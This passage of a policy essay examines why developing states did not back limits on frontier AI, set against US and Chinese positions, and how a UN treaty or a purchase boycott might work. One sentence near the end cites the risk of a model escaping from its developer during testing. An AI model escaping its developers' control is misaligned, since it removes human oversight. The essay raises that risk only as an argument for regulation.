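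Görgen explains the low membership differently. Writing for the Swiss-Maltese foundation Diplo, he describes governments of the Global South as watching "from the sidelines" while Washington and the laboratories decide who will have authority over the models. In his account, these governments were absent from the meetings where the decisions were made, which would make exclusion, rather than resistance, the cause. This explanation fits the White House lunch very well but the September call less well, because that text remained open to every country for months and most of the G77 had still not signed by late November.

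Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Those governments can hardly have resisted frontier limits in earlier talks, and they may have had no policy.

### Cover for the two powers

Governments that oppose limits on frontier AI prefer not to do so alone. In theory, the G77's emphasis on access gives Washington and Beijing a respectable reason to refuse limits, because they can say that the world's poor want more AI and that a pause would deny it to them.

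The best American evidence for this comes from the first half of 2026. The United States endorsed India's declaration in New Delhi, which set no limit, and in June it joined 34 other countries in signing a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach. An American diplomat could then reasonably claim that many governments shared Washington's view of AI policy.

The timing is evidence against a larger effect. A year earlier, Washington had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, which put access first. It apparently objected in part to developing states' priorities, so they can hardly have been its excuse for refusing. Trump's reasons in 2026 were that the danger was a hoax and the campaign a conspiracy. Støre heard a third from him, that all that matters is "beating China in the competition". None of these reasons depends on resistance from developing states such as Malawi.

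The suspicion is more plausible for China. It joins the G77's statements, sponsors resolutions on capacity-building, and tells the UN that AI should benefit everyone. As long as the G77 asks for development to come first and for decisions to be made in the UN, China can stay out of a European initiative and still appear to side with the majority. But this is an inference from China's position. China has not publicly rejected a limit, nor has it cited developing states as a reason to reject one.

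People trying to bring about controls attributed their difficulties to obstacles other than developing states. Leaders and their aides told the *Wall Street Journal* that Washington was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving American stocks and growth. Guterres cited geopolitical divides and said the countries with the most frontier AI capacity should contact each other and agree on common guard rails. The Associated Press also cited rivalry with China and the profit motive.

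That silence should not count for too much, because a diplomat who hopes to get Nigeria's signature will not blame Nigeria when speaking to a reporter. But Støre was quite willing to criticise the American president, whose support he needed most.

### If every developing state had agreed

Most developing states do want a binding limit on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 Russia and the United States used the consensus rule in the negotiations to keep a promise of prohibitions out of the plan.

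The United States would probably still have blocked limits on frontier AI in any forum that needs its consent, even if all developing states had supported them. Their support could have achieved more in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The G77 alone has slightly more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to open treaty talks even if the Assembly classed the matter as an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority. The red-lines campaign had hoped for an invitation to negotiate such a treaty by the end of 2026.

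This is the clearest thing that the lack of Southern support may have prevented, but this is uncertain because nobody tried. Norway and Finland published an open appeal instead of a draft resolution, and in it they only suggested that UN members "explore" an institution. Perhaps they expected the G77 to oppose anything firmer. They may equally have wanted to act within days, while the summer's incidents were still in the news, or may not have wanted firm limits themselves.

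A treaty negotiated that way would also have bound only the states that joined. A weapons treaty with this limit still has some value, because well over a hundred of the willing states have armies that could one day buy autonomous drones. The Mine Ban Treaty got rid of millions of mines without the United States, Russia or China, because its members had large stocks of their own to destroy. Most states that might join a treaty on frontier AI, however, have no frontier models to give up.

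Treaty members' strongest means of enforcement would be refusing to buy. A treaty with 150 members could forbid the sale of any model that had not passed an independent test, which might well change what OpenAI does before a release. Buyers would find a limit on capability much harder to enforce. A company could train a more powerful system, keep it for its own research or sell it only to Americans, and still offer the permitted version abroad, so the risk of a model escaping from its developer during testing would be unchanged.

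A boycott would also do the most harm to the states that care most about access. If a developer failed the test and the members boycotted it as promised, a clinic in Malawi would lose its software like everyone else, but it would have fewer doctors to fall back on than a clinic in Norway. Shared chips, open models and a fund would therefore help a treaty as well as its poorer members, because a government with an alternative can more easily enforce a rule against its supplier.
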